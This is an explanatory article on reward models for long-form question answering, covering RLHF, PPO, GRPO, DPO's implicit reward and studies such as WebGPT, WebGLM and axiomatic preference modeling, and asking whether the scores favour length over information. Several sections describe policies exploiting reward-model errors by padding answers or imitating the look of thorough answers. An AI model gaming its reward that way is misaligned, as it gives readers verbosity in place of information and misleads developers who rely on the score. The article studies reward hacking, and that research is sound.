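# Reward models for informative language-model answers, and whether they reward length instead

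## What a reward model is and what counts as an informative answer

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a question and an answer and returns a numerical score, which is higher for answers that people would be more likely to choose. Developers use these scores to train language models, the programs behind chatbots, which write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions, usually by having it imitate example answers, which produces the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model. They then collect people's preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they adjust the language model, called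 the policy in this step, so that its answers earn higher scores.

Scores of this kind matter most in long-form question answering, where someone asks an open question and gets back a paragraph or more. A question like "How can I sleep better?" has no answer key, so developers use a learned score instead. They hope that a policy trained on the score will give readers more information. But the score may rise with length, and then the policy can increase it by writing more words about the same few facts.

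### From choices to scores

Reward models learn from preference pairs, each made up of a question, two answers and a label marking which answer won. The labels come from different sources, as in the three collections used in *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023). In WebGPT, human annotators compared answers to open questions. In a set of technical questions from Stack Exchange, the answer with more upvotes wins. In RLCD, a program produced the losing answers, for example by adding an instruction to be unhelpful.

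Annotators can also rank more than two answers at once. In OpenAI's InstructGPT project, they ranked four to nine answers per question, and nine ranked answers yield 36 pairs. Some annotators also grade how much better the winner is, though Lambert reports that developers most often discard this margin and keep only which answer won. None of these labels include the annotator's reason, so the data doesn't show whether an annotator chose an answer for its three extra facts or because it looked thorough.

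To turn wins and losses into scores, most reward models rely on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answers A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the chance that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The probability that a person prefers the first answer to the second depends only on the gap between their scores, so a single score means nothing by itself. Scores of 1.2 and 0.2 give the first answer a 73% chance of being preferred, and so do scores of 101.2 and 100.2. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 2 gives the higher-scoring answer 88%.

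Developers start with a language model and add a small layer that computes a single score from the model's internal state at the last token. For each pair of answers, the program computes both scores and then a loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the actual winner. With scores of 1.2 and 0.2, the loss is 0.31 if the first answer won and 1.31 if it lost. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the average loss. Any regularity that separates winners from losers helps reduce it, whether that is accuracy, tone, tidy lists or the number of words, none of which appears in the formula.

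### Three forms of scorer

The standard reward model outputs a single number. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) calls this type discriminative, and its other two categories are generative and implicit.

A generative scorer, better known as an LLM judge, is a language model that reads the question and the candidate answers and writes a verdict. Developers either prompt an existing model or tune one for the job. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) describes a variant in which they ask the model whether an answer is good and use the probability of the word "Yes" as the score. Lambert reprints an early and influential judging prompt from the chatbot evaluation MT-Bench. It instructs the judge to consider depth and level of detail and, a few lines later, to disregard length, which is difficult because detail takes words. Lambert also says that generative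 scorers have tended to score lower than standard reward models on reward model benchmarks.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on the preference pairs without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the winning answers relative to the losing ones, compared with a frozen copy of the starting model. The trained model can write answers, but it also implies a score for any answer, called an implicit reward, which is higher the more training has raised that answer's probability. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* points out that a standard reward model and an implicit one can share the same preference pairs, loss and starting model, and differ only in how they compute the score. If two such reward models treat long answers differently, the data cannot be the reason.

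### How a score trains a language model

The simplest use of a reward model's scores involves no training. In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes N answers to a question, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. This method can only choose among answers that the language model already writes, so if the longest of eight answers is 150 words, best-of-8 will not return a 300-word answer.

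Proximal policy optimization (PPO) changes the model itself. The model being trained, called the policy, writes an answer, and the reward model scores it. Another network, the value function, estimates at each token how much reward to expect from that point on. The advantage is the actual reward minus this estimate. PPO makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. To limit the size of each update, it stops pushing a token's probability in the desired direction once the ratio of the new probability to the old one passes a set limit.

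Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) drops the value function and compares answers with each other. The policy generates several answers to the same question, and each answer's advantage is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four answers score 1.2, 0.7, 0.2 and −0.1. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.5, so the best answer gets an advantage of roughly +1.4 and the worst roughly −1.2. In the usual version, every token of an answer receives the same advantage, so if the best answer contains two good facts and a sentence of filler, GRPO makes the filler more likely along with the facts.

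A policy that chases the score alone may end up exploiting the reward model's errors. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the SFT model. The objective, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives it in slightly fuller notation, is

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y}\big[\, r(x, y) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \,\big]$$

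Here $x$ is a question from the training set, $y$ is the policy $\pi_\theta$'s answer to it, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many questions and answers. The term $r(x, y)$ is the reward model's score, so training favours answers that score highly. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have drifted from those of the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and is zero when the two are identical. The number $\beta$ sets how heavily this drift is penalised.

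In practice, the program estimates the penalty token by token, as the log-probability of the token under the policy minus its log-probability under the reference model. If the policy gives a token a 50% probability and the reference model gives it 25%, the difference is 0.69. At a $\beta$ of 0.04, the standard setting of Singhal and colleagues, that token lowers the score by 0.028 points. The penalty discourages every kind of drift and doesn't specifically limit length. If the SFT model already writes long answers occasionally, the policy can come to write them regularly and incur only the usual penalty. Lambert describes the KL penalty as part of most RLHF implementations as of 2026, although developers who train reasoning models on checkable answers often switch it off.

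### Information, padding and length

Informativeness is how much correct and relevant content an answer gives to the person who asked. Verbosity is the use of words that add no such content. Length bias is a difference in score that length causes between answers with equally good content.

Not everyone uses the words this way. The annotation guide of *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public collection of human judgements, counts a response as verbose whether its length comes from repetition or from rich and insightful detail. An annotator following it could give a padded answer and an excellent one the same verbosity mark. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) stays closer to the narrow sense. Its benchmark looks for the minimum sufficient information and treats redundant text as a fault.

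Length bias can favour short answers as well as long ones, though the term often refers only to a preference for long answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) set the standard that length should not affect reward when correctness is fixed, and found reward models that violated it in each direction. A measure of the bias therefore needs a sign. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) takes a judge's accuracy on pairs where the longer answer is correct and subtracts its accuracy on pairs where the shorter answer is correct. Accuracies of 80% and 60% would give +20 points, indicating a bias towards longer answers. This measure requires no new answers, but it does not hold content fixed, so a gap could also arise if the correct choice happens to be more obvious in the pairs where the longer answer is correct.

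A small example shows that a longer answer is not always more informative. Lambert prints two answers to the question of how to improve one's sleep. The short one, written in the style of an early language model, gives four pieces of advice in 24 words: keeping a regular bedtime, avoiding late caffeine, and making the bedroom quiet and dark. The long one gives nine in about 115 words: dimming the lights in the last hour, avoiding caffeine after lunch, drinking little alcohol, getting up if sleep will not come, keeping a fixed wake time, getting morning light, keeping the room cool, keeping it dark, and seeing a clinician if the trouble persists. Adding 24 words to the short answer about how much good sleep matters to everyone would double its length without adding any advice.

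| Answer | Pieces of advice | Words | Advice per 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 4 | 24 | 16.7 |
| Short, padded | 4 | 48 | 8.3 |
| Long | 9 | about 115 | about 7.8 |

The long answer contains the most facts, and the other two contain the same number. The short answer has the most facts per word, and the padded answer has slightly more than the long one, though hardly anyone would call the padded answer better. Counting the three reasons that the long answer gives for its advice would reverse the order of those two, because it would raise the long answer to about 10 facts per 100 words. Facts per word is a measure of economy. A reader who wants to sleep better and has a minute to spare learns most from the long answer, provided that the advice is sound, but a reader who asked for one quick tip does not need most of it. The long answer is also somewhat wordy, since a one-line rule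 near the end largely repeats the advice on wake time and caffeine.

### Why a link between score and length proves little

Suppose a reward model gives the long answer 1.2 and the short one 0.2. It may have rewarded the long answer's five extra pieces of advice, or its 90 extra words. We can't tell which from these two scores, or even from a thousand such pairs if the longer answer nearly always contains more information.

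*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) splits the quality of an answer into desirability, which covers matters such as correctness and consistency, and information mass, the amount of information in the text. In GPT-4's answers, information mass rose with word count. When an answer was repeated three times over, which added length but no information, a GPT-4 judge chose it less often than the original, so that judge, at least, was not just counting words. The paper measures information mass by conditional entropy, roughly how unpredictable the text is given the question. A false statement can be just as unpredictable as a true one, so an answer with more information mass is not necessarily more informative.

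Singhal and colleagues grant that length may be legitimate to optimize, because longer answers may be more informative. But they doubted that this fully explained their results, since a reward based on length alone reproduced most of the improvement they got from a learned reward model. Determining whether a reward model rewards informativeness or length itself takes more than one kind of evidence.

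A derivation works out what follows from a loss or an objective. Given its assumptions, it can prove that a scoring rule allows length to affect the score, and in which direction. The size of the effect in a real model depends on the preference pairs, so it cannot be derived from mathematics alone.

Observations can show how often people choose the longer of two answers in ordinary use, or how steeply scores rise with word count. Unless someone has also measured the content, they can't show whether content or length caused the preference or the higher score.

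Tests on fixed answers can separate a preference for information from a preference for length, because the experimenter controls how the answers differ. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) built 50 pairs in which one answer expands the other to about 2.8 times its length, and a fair judge should call a tie. In another 25 pairs, one answer is cut short, and a fair judge should choose the longer one. A judge that counts words picks the longer answer in both sets, while one that reads for content picks it only in the truncated pairs. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) explains that a rewrite can change fluency and style along with length, and that it is hard to ensure equal quality when comparing separately written answers. Such tests also cover only the answers that somebody thought to include.

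A policy in training isn't limited to the answers in a test set, and over many updates it can start to produce kinds of answers that no test set contains. Only a training experiment can show what it will write. If experimenters change only the reward between runs, they can also measure how much of the added length the reward caused. Whether the experiment shows that readers learn more from the answers depends on how the experimenters grade them. If the grader is an LLM judge that favors longer answers, a longer answer can win without adding any facts. Counting the correct and relevant statements in the policy's answers before and after training is a more direct test.

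## Training a scorer to prefer thorough answers

A reward model learns whatever distinguishes preferred answers from rejected ones, so developers can try to make it reward thoroughness by controlling which answers are labeled as preferred. OpenAI's WebGPT used paid annotators to choose the preferred answers. A later system, WebGLM, used forum votes, and a Microsoft project after that had a language model write some of the preferred answers to specification.

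### WebGPT and human comparisons

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to answer questions using a text-based web browser. The model typed commands to search, open links and quote passages, then wrote an answer that cited those passages. Nearly all the questions came from ELI5 ("Explain Like I'm Five"), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The researchers first trained the model to imitate about 6,000 recordings of people doing the task. They then used about 21,500 comparisons between pairs of answers to train and test a reward model.

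Contractors spent about ten minutes on each comparison. Their instructions ranked the criteria from most to least important: unsupported claims, whether the answer addressed the core question, additional helpful information, coherence and citation errors, and irrelevant information. Under this ranking, an answer with one more useful fact and two irrelevant sentences should usually beat an answer with neither. Contractors could give irrelevance a higher priority only in extreme cases.

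Nakano and colleagues trained the reward model only on annotators' overall verdicts of whether one answer was better than, worse than or as good as another. They also tried training it to predict some of the annotators' more detailed ratings, such as how well sources supported each claim, but this did not significantly improve its accuracy. The verdicts were noisy, since two annotators agreed only 73% of the time.

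Nakano and colleagues used the scores for best-of-N sampling and for PPO training. Annotators preferred the largest model's best-of-64 answer to a single answer from the imitation-trained model 68% of the time. For the model trained with PPO on the same reward model, the rate was 58%, and combining the two methods improved little on best-of-64 alone. The researchers suggested several reasons, including that reinforcement learning exploits a reward model's errors more easily than best-of-N sampling does.

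The final system used imitation and best-of-64. Annotators preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. Neither figure adjusts for length. The Reddit comparison is easier to win because many ELI5 questions attract only a few low-effort replies. One question, which the researchers picked at random, was why some words count as bad. The top-voted Reddit user replied with a 34-word podcast recommendation. WebGPT's answer is about 130 words long and contains far more information, but its first 36 words only restate the question. The reward model ranked this answer above 63 others, though a single example can't show whether the opening helped its ranking.

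Length could help much less on TruthfulQA, a set of short questions that invite common misconceptions, because Nakano and colleagues cut every answer to 50 tokens. Their best model's answers were true 75% of the time, and both true and informative 54% of the time. That beat GPT-3, but the gain may be due to web search as easily as to the reward model.

Nakano and colleagues released 19,578 of the comparisons. Other researchers have used them since, including Singhal and colleagues for their PPO experiments on length.

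### WebGLM and forum upvotes

Comparisons that take trained contractors ten minutes each are expensive, so *WebGLM* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) trains its scorer on upvotes from question-and-answer forums instead. The system retrieves passages from the web, a language model with 10 billion parameters writes several answers, and the scorer selects one.

In a preliminary study, the scorer gave higher scores to longer answers than to better ones. To counter this, Liu and colleagues cut longer training answers to the median length for their question and discarded answers less than half that length. If the median is 150 words, a 400-word answer loses its last 250 words and a 70-word answer is discarded. They then paired only answers more than five places apart in the vote ranking, which left 249,000 pairs from 93,000 questions.

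Truncating answers at the median length stops the scorer from learning that 400 words beat 150, but it can still learn to prefer length, because one answer below the median can be twice as long as another. Truncation also makes thoroughness harder to learn. People voted on the complete answers, but the scorer is trained only on the part left after the cut. If the useful material came late in the winning answer, the scorer is trained to prefer that answer without the text that made it win.

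On ELI5 test answers, the finished scorer picked the higher-voted answer in 59.6% of pairs, compared with 56.9% for a much smaller model without this preparation. Expert graders also compared the system with and without the scorer on 272 questions. Using the scorer to select answers raised the average correctness grade from 2.757 to 2.810 out of 3 and reduced the share of answers with redundant text from 3.9% to 2.1%. A scorer that still favoured length would more likely have raised that share, but the drop was about five answers. Liu and colleagues used the scorer only to select answers because they considered reinforcement learning too costly.

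### Building pairs by rule

Upvotes and annotators' verdicts record which answer people preferred, but not why. In *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering*, Rosset, Zheng and colleagues (2023) tried to address this by constructing pairs in which one answer is better in a known way. They called their rules for constructing the pairs axioms, although their annotators sometimes disagreed with the rules.

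The scorer reads a question and an answer as one sequence of up to 2,048 tokens and returns a single number. The sequence can also include evidence passages, such as search results. The main version has about 220 million parameters, which is small for a language model, and a larger version has 7 billion.

Instead of the Bradley–Terry loss, Rosset and colleagues used a margin loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \max\big(0,\; \lambda - [f(x^{+}) - f(x^{-})]\big)$$

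Here $x^{+}$ is the question with the winning answer, $x^{-}$ is the question with the losing answer, and $f$ is the score. The margin $\lambda$ is the lead the winner should have. With a margin of 0.25, scores of 0.9 for the winner and 0.5 for the loser give a loss of zero. Scores of 0.6 and 0.5 give a loss of 0.15, and swapping them raises the loss to 0.35. Widening the gap always lowers the Bradley–Terry loss a little, whereas the margin loss stops changing the scores once the lead reaches $\lambda$.

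For two forum answers, the margin is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of their upvotes. Compared with an answer that has 10 votes, one with 100 votes should score 1 point higher and one with 20 votes should score 0.3 higher. Model-written answers have no votes, so pairs containing them got a fixed margin of 0.25, about the same as for 18 votes against 10.

Six rules decide which answer wins. Forum answers came from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and ChatGPT wrote the machine answers.

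| Rule | Winning answer | Losing answer | Training questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | Forum answer with more upvotes | Forum answer with fewer upvotes | 905,000 |
| Relevance | Any answer to the question | Answer to a similar but different question | 905,000 |
| Groundedness | ChatGPT answer written with search results | ChatGPT answer written from memory | 35,000 |
| Truthfulness | Uncorrupted answer | ChatGPT answer with its facts deliberately corrupted | 50,000 |
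| Relevant grounding | ChatGPT answer written from relevant passages | ChatGPT answer written from irrelevant passages | 44,000 |
| Thoroughness | ChatGPT's merger of the two most upvoted answers | Forum answer with fewer upvotes than either | 69,000 |

Rosset and colleagues designed the relevance rule partly to control for length. They picked the losing, off-topic answers in proportion to their upvotes, so popular, well-written answers often lose because they address the wrong question. A scorer that judged only polish or length would get many of these pairs wrong. The rule does not discourage relying on polish or length when both answers are on topic, which is when the scorer has to distinguish thoroughness from padding.

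Before training, annotators judged samples of the pairs, and Rosset and colleagues removed any type of pair in which annotators chose the intended winner less than 70% of the time. The basic groundedness pair failed because annotators preferred the answer written with search results in only 57.4% of cases. One of the truthfulness pairs also failed because annotators preferred the top-voted human answer to ChatGPT's deliberately false one only 61.0% of the time.

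### The thoroughness rule

The thoroughness rule assumes that combining two people's good answers should cover more of the question than either answer does alone. Rosset and colleagues gave ChatGPT the question and its two most upvoted answers and asked for an improved answer. The prompt allowed ChatGPT to use elements from both answers or only one, and to add valuable information of its own. They then labeled ChatGPT's answer the winner over answers with fewer votes than both originals.

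ChatGPT could have met the request by pasting the two answers together. To catch this, Rosset and colleagues counted how many n-grams, or short runs of consecutive words, the merged answer $C$ shared with the originals $A$ and $B$:

$$u = \frac{|C \cap A|}{|A|} + \frac{|C \cap B|}{|B|}$$

The sum is 0 if the merged answer reuses nothing and 2 if it reuses everything. Only merged answers with a sum between 0.35 and 1.85 were kept, so an answer that repeats 90% of both originals passes with 1.8. The formula does not include the merged answer's length, so adding 200 words of filler would not change the sum.

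Rosset and colleagues do not report the average length of the merged answers, but their appendix contains an example, in which someone asked why conferences want authors' names if reviewing is anonymous. The most upvoted answer has 55 words and the second has 32, while the merged answer has 108, more than both together. It gives three reasons: checking for conflicts of interest, keeping a paper away from a reviewer who co-wrote it, and preventing changes to the list of authors after acceptance. Neither original gives all three. But 32 of the merged answer's words are in a sentence about fairness and a closing sentence that adds nothing, and it leaves out the first answer's point that anonymity applies to reviewers and authors, not to the organisers.

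If this example is typical, the winning answer under the thoroughness rule covers more of the question, is longer, and has ChatGPT's style instead of a forum user's. The scorer can lower its loss by learning any of these differences. Some of the other rules make machine-written answers lose, which limits how much the scorer can lower its loss by learning ChatGPT's style alone. None of the six rules makes a padded answer lose to its own shorter original, so nothing in the training data directly teaches the scorer that extra words can be worthless.

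### What the thoroughness pairs changed

To compare the scorer with people, Rosset and colleagues assembled 500 difficult questions that have no single right answer, such as how deforestation affects animals. They collected answers from several language models, some with web search, and at least three annotators judged each pair. The small scorer gave the higher score to the majority's choice in 66.8% of pairs. GPT-4 agreed with the majority in 65.4%, although it saw the competing answers together and wrote a critique before grading them. But GPT-4 declared a tie in 8.9% of pairs, which the annotators could not do because their six-point scale had no middle option. If the 65.4% figure counts those ties as disagreements, GPT-4 agreed with the majority in about 72% of the pairs where it made a choice, which is higher than the small scorer's rate.

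GPT-4's answers beat ChatGPT's in 94% of pairs in this test. Annotators also marked faults, calling ChatGPT's answers too narrow in 37.2% of these pairs and GPT-4's in 4.0%. They marked repetition about equally often for both models, in 8.8% and 10.8%. People who compared these answers carefully seemed to care about coverage, so a scorer that recognised it would be useful.

Rosset and colleagues trained several scorers with different sets of rules, so comparing them shows what each addition did. All numbers below are percentages except the Stack Exchange ranking, which is a score out of 100. The scorers have 220 million parameters unless marked otherwise.

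| Scorer | Merged answer scores above top-voted one | Agreement with annotators on hard questions | Correct choices on WebGPT pairs | Stack Exchange ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer wins | not tested | not tested | 56.7 | 15.0 |
| Upvotes only | 25.7 | 38.3 | 51.1 | 31.2 |
| Upvotes and relevance | 47.0 | 34.2 | 55.7 | 64.3 |
| All rules except thoroughness | 59.7 | 65.9 | 58.6 | 65.8 |
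| All six rules | 97.4 | 66.8 | 58.1 | 64.6 |
| All six rules, 7 billion parameters | 99.0 | not tested | 59.9 | 74.9 |
| Same, with margins from GPT-4 | 59.0 | not tested | 61.3 | 74.9 |

With the thoroughness pairs added, the small scorer placed merged answers above the top-voted human answer 97.4% of the time, up from 59.7%. This comparison is harder than those in training, which paired merged answers only with lower-voted ones. But agreement with annotators on the hard questions rose by less than one point, and results on WebGPT pairs and Stack Exchange got slightly worse. Judging by these tests, the scorer learned little beyond how to recognise merged answers.

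The scorer also preferred merged answers more often than people did. It favored them 97.4% of the time, while annotators preferred the merged answer to the top-voted one in 80.3% of 249 pairs. Some of this gap may come from careless human choices. But a scorer that can't distinguish good mergers from bad ones does best by always choosing the merger, and this one nearly did. A policy trained on such a score might earn reward by imitating the look of a merged answer, even when it adds no information.

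For the last row of the table, Rosset and colleagues set the margins differently. GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 100, and the difference between the grades in each pair determined the margin. They dropped pairs with a difference of less than 5. With these margins, the 7-billion-parameter scorer placed the merged answer first only 59.0% of the time, down from 99.0% and well below the human rate. GPT-4's own preferences don't explain the drop, because it preferred the merged answer in 77.5% of pairs when Rosset and colleagues asked it directly.

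Both 7-billion-parameter scorers give the same Stack Exchange ranking, and their accuracy on WebGPT pairs differs by 1.4 points. Yet their judgments must differ on at least 40% of the merged answers. A developer who looked only at the first two results could think the scorers were nearly interchangeable, then use them to train policies that write quite different answers.

The evidence passages had a clearer effect. The small scorer trained on all six rules ranked ChatGPT's search-based answer above its answer from memory in 53.4% of test pairs without the passages and 79.0% with them. The answers were identical in both conditions, so their length cannot explain the change. The scorer may have checked the claims against the passages, or it may only have matched their wording, since ChatGPT had used the same passages to write the search-based answers.

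### Whether the scorer ignores length

Rosset and colleagues list among their contributions models that score human and machine answers on one scale, "normalizing out spurious signals such as length and style". But later in the paper, after comparing the two 7-billion-parameter scorers, they concede that even large preference models can overfit to the style and length of machine-written answers. They recommend GPT-4's graded margins as a defence against this.

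Their test on WebGPT's comparisons gives the claim little support. In the 17,622 pairs with a clear winner, winning answers averaged 137 words and losing answers 127, and always choosing the longer answer was right 56.7% of the time. The scorers trained on all six rules were right 58.1% to 61.3% of the time. With so many pairs, sampling error is only about 0.4 points, so even the smallest lead over word counting is probably real, though it is small for a system that reads the text. Annotator disagreement keeps any scorer far from 100%, but a reward model from the OpenAssistant project, which had trained on WebGPT data, reached 76.5%.

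These accuracies could come from a scorer that relies on length plus a little other information, or from one that ignores length and is right about equally often for other reasons. Distinguishing the two would require knowing how often the scorer chose the longer answer when the longer answer was wrong, which Rosset and colleagues do not report.

The gap between length and the scorers looks much more impressive on the forum ranking. For each Stack Exchange question, a scorer ranks about 44 candidate answers and gets 100 divided by the rank it gives the top-voted answer, so first place counts 100 and second place 50. Averaged over all questions, a random order would score about 10, ranking by length scores 15.0, and the small scorer trained on all six rules scores 64.6.

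However, around 40 of the 44 candidates are answers to other questions. Ranking by length was bound to do badly because word count can't show that an answer about coffee machines doesn't belong under a question about sleep. The table shows that the scorer's advantage comes mainly from the relevance rule. Adding that rule to the upvotes raised the ranking result from 31.2 to 64.3, and the next four rules added a total of 0.3. The test is good evidence that the scorer can distinguish on-topic answers from off-topic ones, but it gives little evidence about whether the scorer gives a higher score to the longer of two relevant answers.

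In the appendix, Rosset and colleagues give more direct evidence by correlating length with score for answers to the 500 hard questions. Vicuna, an open language model with 13 billion parameters, wrote some of these answers without sources. For these, the rank correlation was −0.7, so longer answers got clearly lower scores. Rosset and colleagues find this reasonable because a longer answer is unlikely to be right without evidence. When Vicuna could search the web and the scorer helped select the material, the correlation was +0.13. With web search but no help from the scorer, it was +0.08, too small to distinguish from zero.

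The correlation of −0.7 rules out the possibility that the scorer simply counted words. A smaller bias toward length is still possible, because the longer answers also differed in content. A cleaner test would hold correctness fixed and vary only the length, as Fein and colleagues later did with other reward models.

### The scorer as a reward

Rosset and colleagues considered training a language model with their scorer outside the scope of their paper, so they did not test how well the scorer works as a reward.

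A research assistant based on Vicuna retrieved web pages, used the scorer to choose among them, and revised its answer in small steps, each of which had to raise the score. Annotators preferred the result to Vicuna's plain answer in 59.5% of pairs. They judged fewer of the assistant's answers too narrow (12.7% against 20.5%) or too broad (19.8% against 39.5%). But they marked irrelevant material in 39.1% of its answers, against 16.8% of the plain ones, and repetition in 11.3% against 7.6%.

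Revising answers to raise their score went along with better coverage but also more irrelevant text. The comparison can't show that the scorer caused the irrelevant text, because the assistant also had web search, an obvious source of such text, and plain Vicuna did not. The assistant also revised only one answer at a time, whereas reinforcement learning could spread a score-raising habit to all the model's answers.

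There is little public sign that anyone else has tried the scorer. Rosset and colleagues announced a release on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. In April 2024 its page there, corbyrosset's *axiomatic_preference_model*, had no description and showed no downloads in the past month. A user had asked on the page in December 2023 when the model would be released (odellus, 2023), and nobody had replied by November 2024. As of April 2025, Hugging Face still listed the model's last update as 2 December 2023.

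## How length enters the score of a preference-tuned model

Any model tuned on preference pairs can learn to favour length, because in most preference datasets the winning and losing answers differ in length as well as content. Length also affects DPO-trained models through their implicit reward, which is a sum with one term for every token. Mathematically, this sum can favour either long or short answers, and experiments show which it has favoured in practice.

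### Features that always move together

Suppose every answer in a training set contains one fact per 20 words. One reward model gives 1 point per fact and another gives 0.05 points per word. Both give a 100-word answer with five facts a score of 5, and the two models agree on every other answer in the set, so they predict the same preferences and have the same loss. If someone pads the 100-word answer to 200 words without adding a fact, the fact-based model still gives it 5, but the word-based model gives it 10.

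A reward that combines facts and length fits equally well. Half a point per fact plus 0.025 points per word also gives the original answer 5, and gives the padded one 7.5. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) describe this as a general property of preference data. They write that many reward functions explain the same comparisons, whatever the sample size, so an irrelevant feature can look just like a relevant one.

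Some of this ambiguity is harmless. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), which introduced DPO, proves that adding to the reward an amount that depends only on the question changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy. But the number of words depends on the answer, so a policy trained on the word-based reward can gain by padding its answers, unlike one trained on the fact-based reward.

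Real answers vary in how many facts they contain per word, which helps training distinguish a fact-based reward from a word-based one. For the 100-word answer and its padded copy, the fact-based reward predicts an even split, while the word-based reward predicts that 99% of people will choose the padded copy. If people actually split evenly, the word-based reward has a much higher loss on such pairs. But if these pairs make up only 1% of the training set, relying on words raises the average loss by just 0.018, which is a weak signal when labels are as noisy as WebGPT's. When several rewards fit the data well, the one a model learns depends partly on the course of training, including which pairs it learns most easily.

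### The score implied by a DPO-trained model

The identifiability problem applies to every kind of scorer. To see what DPO adds, we need to derive its implicit reward, which Rafailov and colleagues do from the KL-penalised objective used in reinforcement learning. For a single question $x$, that objective is

$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

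The sum runs over all possible answers $y$, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy writes $y$. The policy that maximises this objective is

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, solve the second formula for $r$ and substitute the result into the first. The objective becomes $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_r)$. The policy can't change the first term, and the KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi_r$, so $\pi_r$ is the best policy.

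The best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that grows with the answer's reward. If $\beta$ is 1 and one answer scores 2 points more than another, the ratio of the first answer's probability to the second's becomes about 7.4 times as large as it was. A smaller $\beta$ makes this multiple larger.

Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

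Calculating $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible answer. But $Z(x)$ depends only on the question, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one answer's score from the other's. DPO therefore puts the first term into the usual loss for preference pairs and trains the language model directly. That term, the implicit reward, is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's probability under the tuned model to its probability under the starting model.

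Rafailov and colleagues also prove that, under mild assumptions, this form can represent any reward that the Bradley–Terry formula allows, apart from the harmless term that depends only on the question. It can therefore represent a reward based on the number of facts, regardless of length, so the form alone does not force a DPO-trained model to favour length.

### A sum over tokens

A language model's probability for an answer is the product of its probabilities for the tokens, each given the text before it. The logarithm turns this product into a sum:

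$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is the text before it. A standard reward model computes its score only at the last token, so the score is not a sum over tokens.

If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the terms of a 100-token answer average +0.02, the answer scores 0.1 × 100 × 0.02 = 0.20. An average of +0.02 means that the tuned model assigns each token a probability about 2% higher, on average, than the starting model did. A 250-token answer whose terms average only +0.01 scores higher, at 0.25, although training raised the probability of its tokens by about half as much.

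When the average per token is negative, extra tokens lower the score. A 250-token answer averaging −0.01 scores −0.25 and loses to a 100-token answer averaging −0.02, which scores −0.20, despite its higher average. Negative averages are common because every answer that training made less probable has a negative average. According to the overview *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), DPO tends to lower the probability of losing answers faster than it raises the probability of winning ones.

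The sign of the average term depends partly on which model wrote the answer. Suppose that at some position the tuned model gives each of two tokens a 50% chance, while the starting model gives them 25% and 75%. The terms are +0.69 for the first token and −0.41 for the second. If the tuned model writes the answer, it picks each token half the time, and the expected term is +0.14. If the starting model writes the answer, it picks the second token 75% of the time, and the expected term is −0.13.

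This holds in general because the expected term is a KL divergence when the tuned model writes the answer and minus a KL divergence when the reference model does. The score of the tuned model's own answer is therefore expected to rise or stay level at every position, and a longer answer has more positions at which it can rise. Chance and the decision to stop also affect the total, so longer answers need not score higher, but a link between length and implicit reward in a model's own answers is unsurprising even if no annotator favoured length.

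### Dividing by length

One remedy is to average the terms instead of adding them up. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small language model, uses this version of DPO with $\beta$ at 5. The report gives the reason that, with a sum, the gap between two answers of different lengths partly reflects length and not quality. Averaging reverses the outcome in both of the examples above:

| Tokens | Average term | Sum, with β at 0.1 | Average, with β at 5 |
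|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +0.02 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 250 | +0.01 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 100 | −0.02 | −0.20 | −0.10 |
| 250 | −0.01 | −0.25 | −0.05 |

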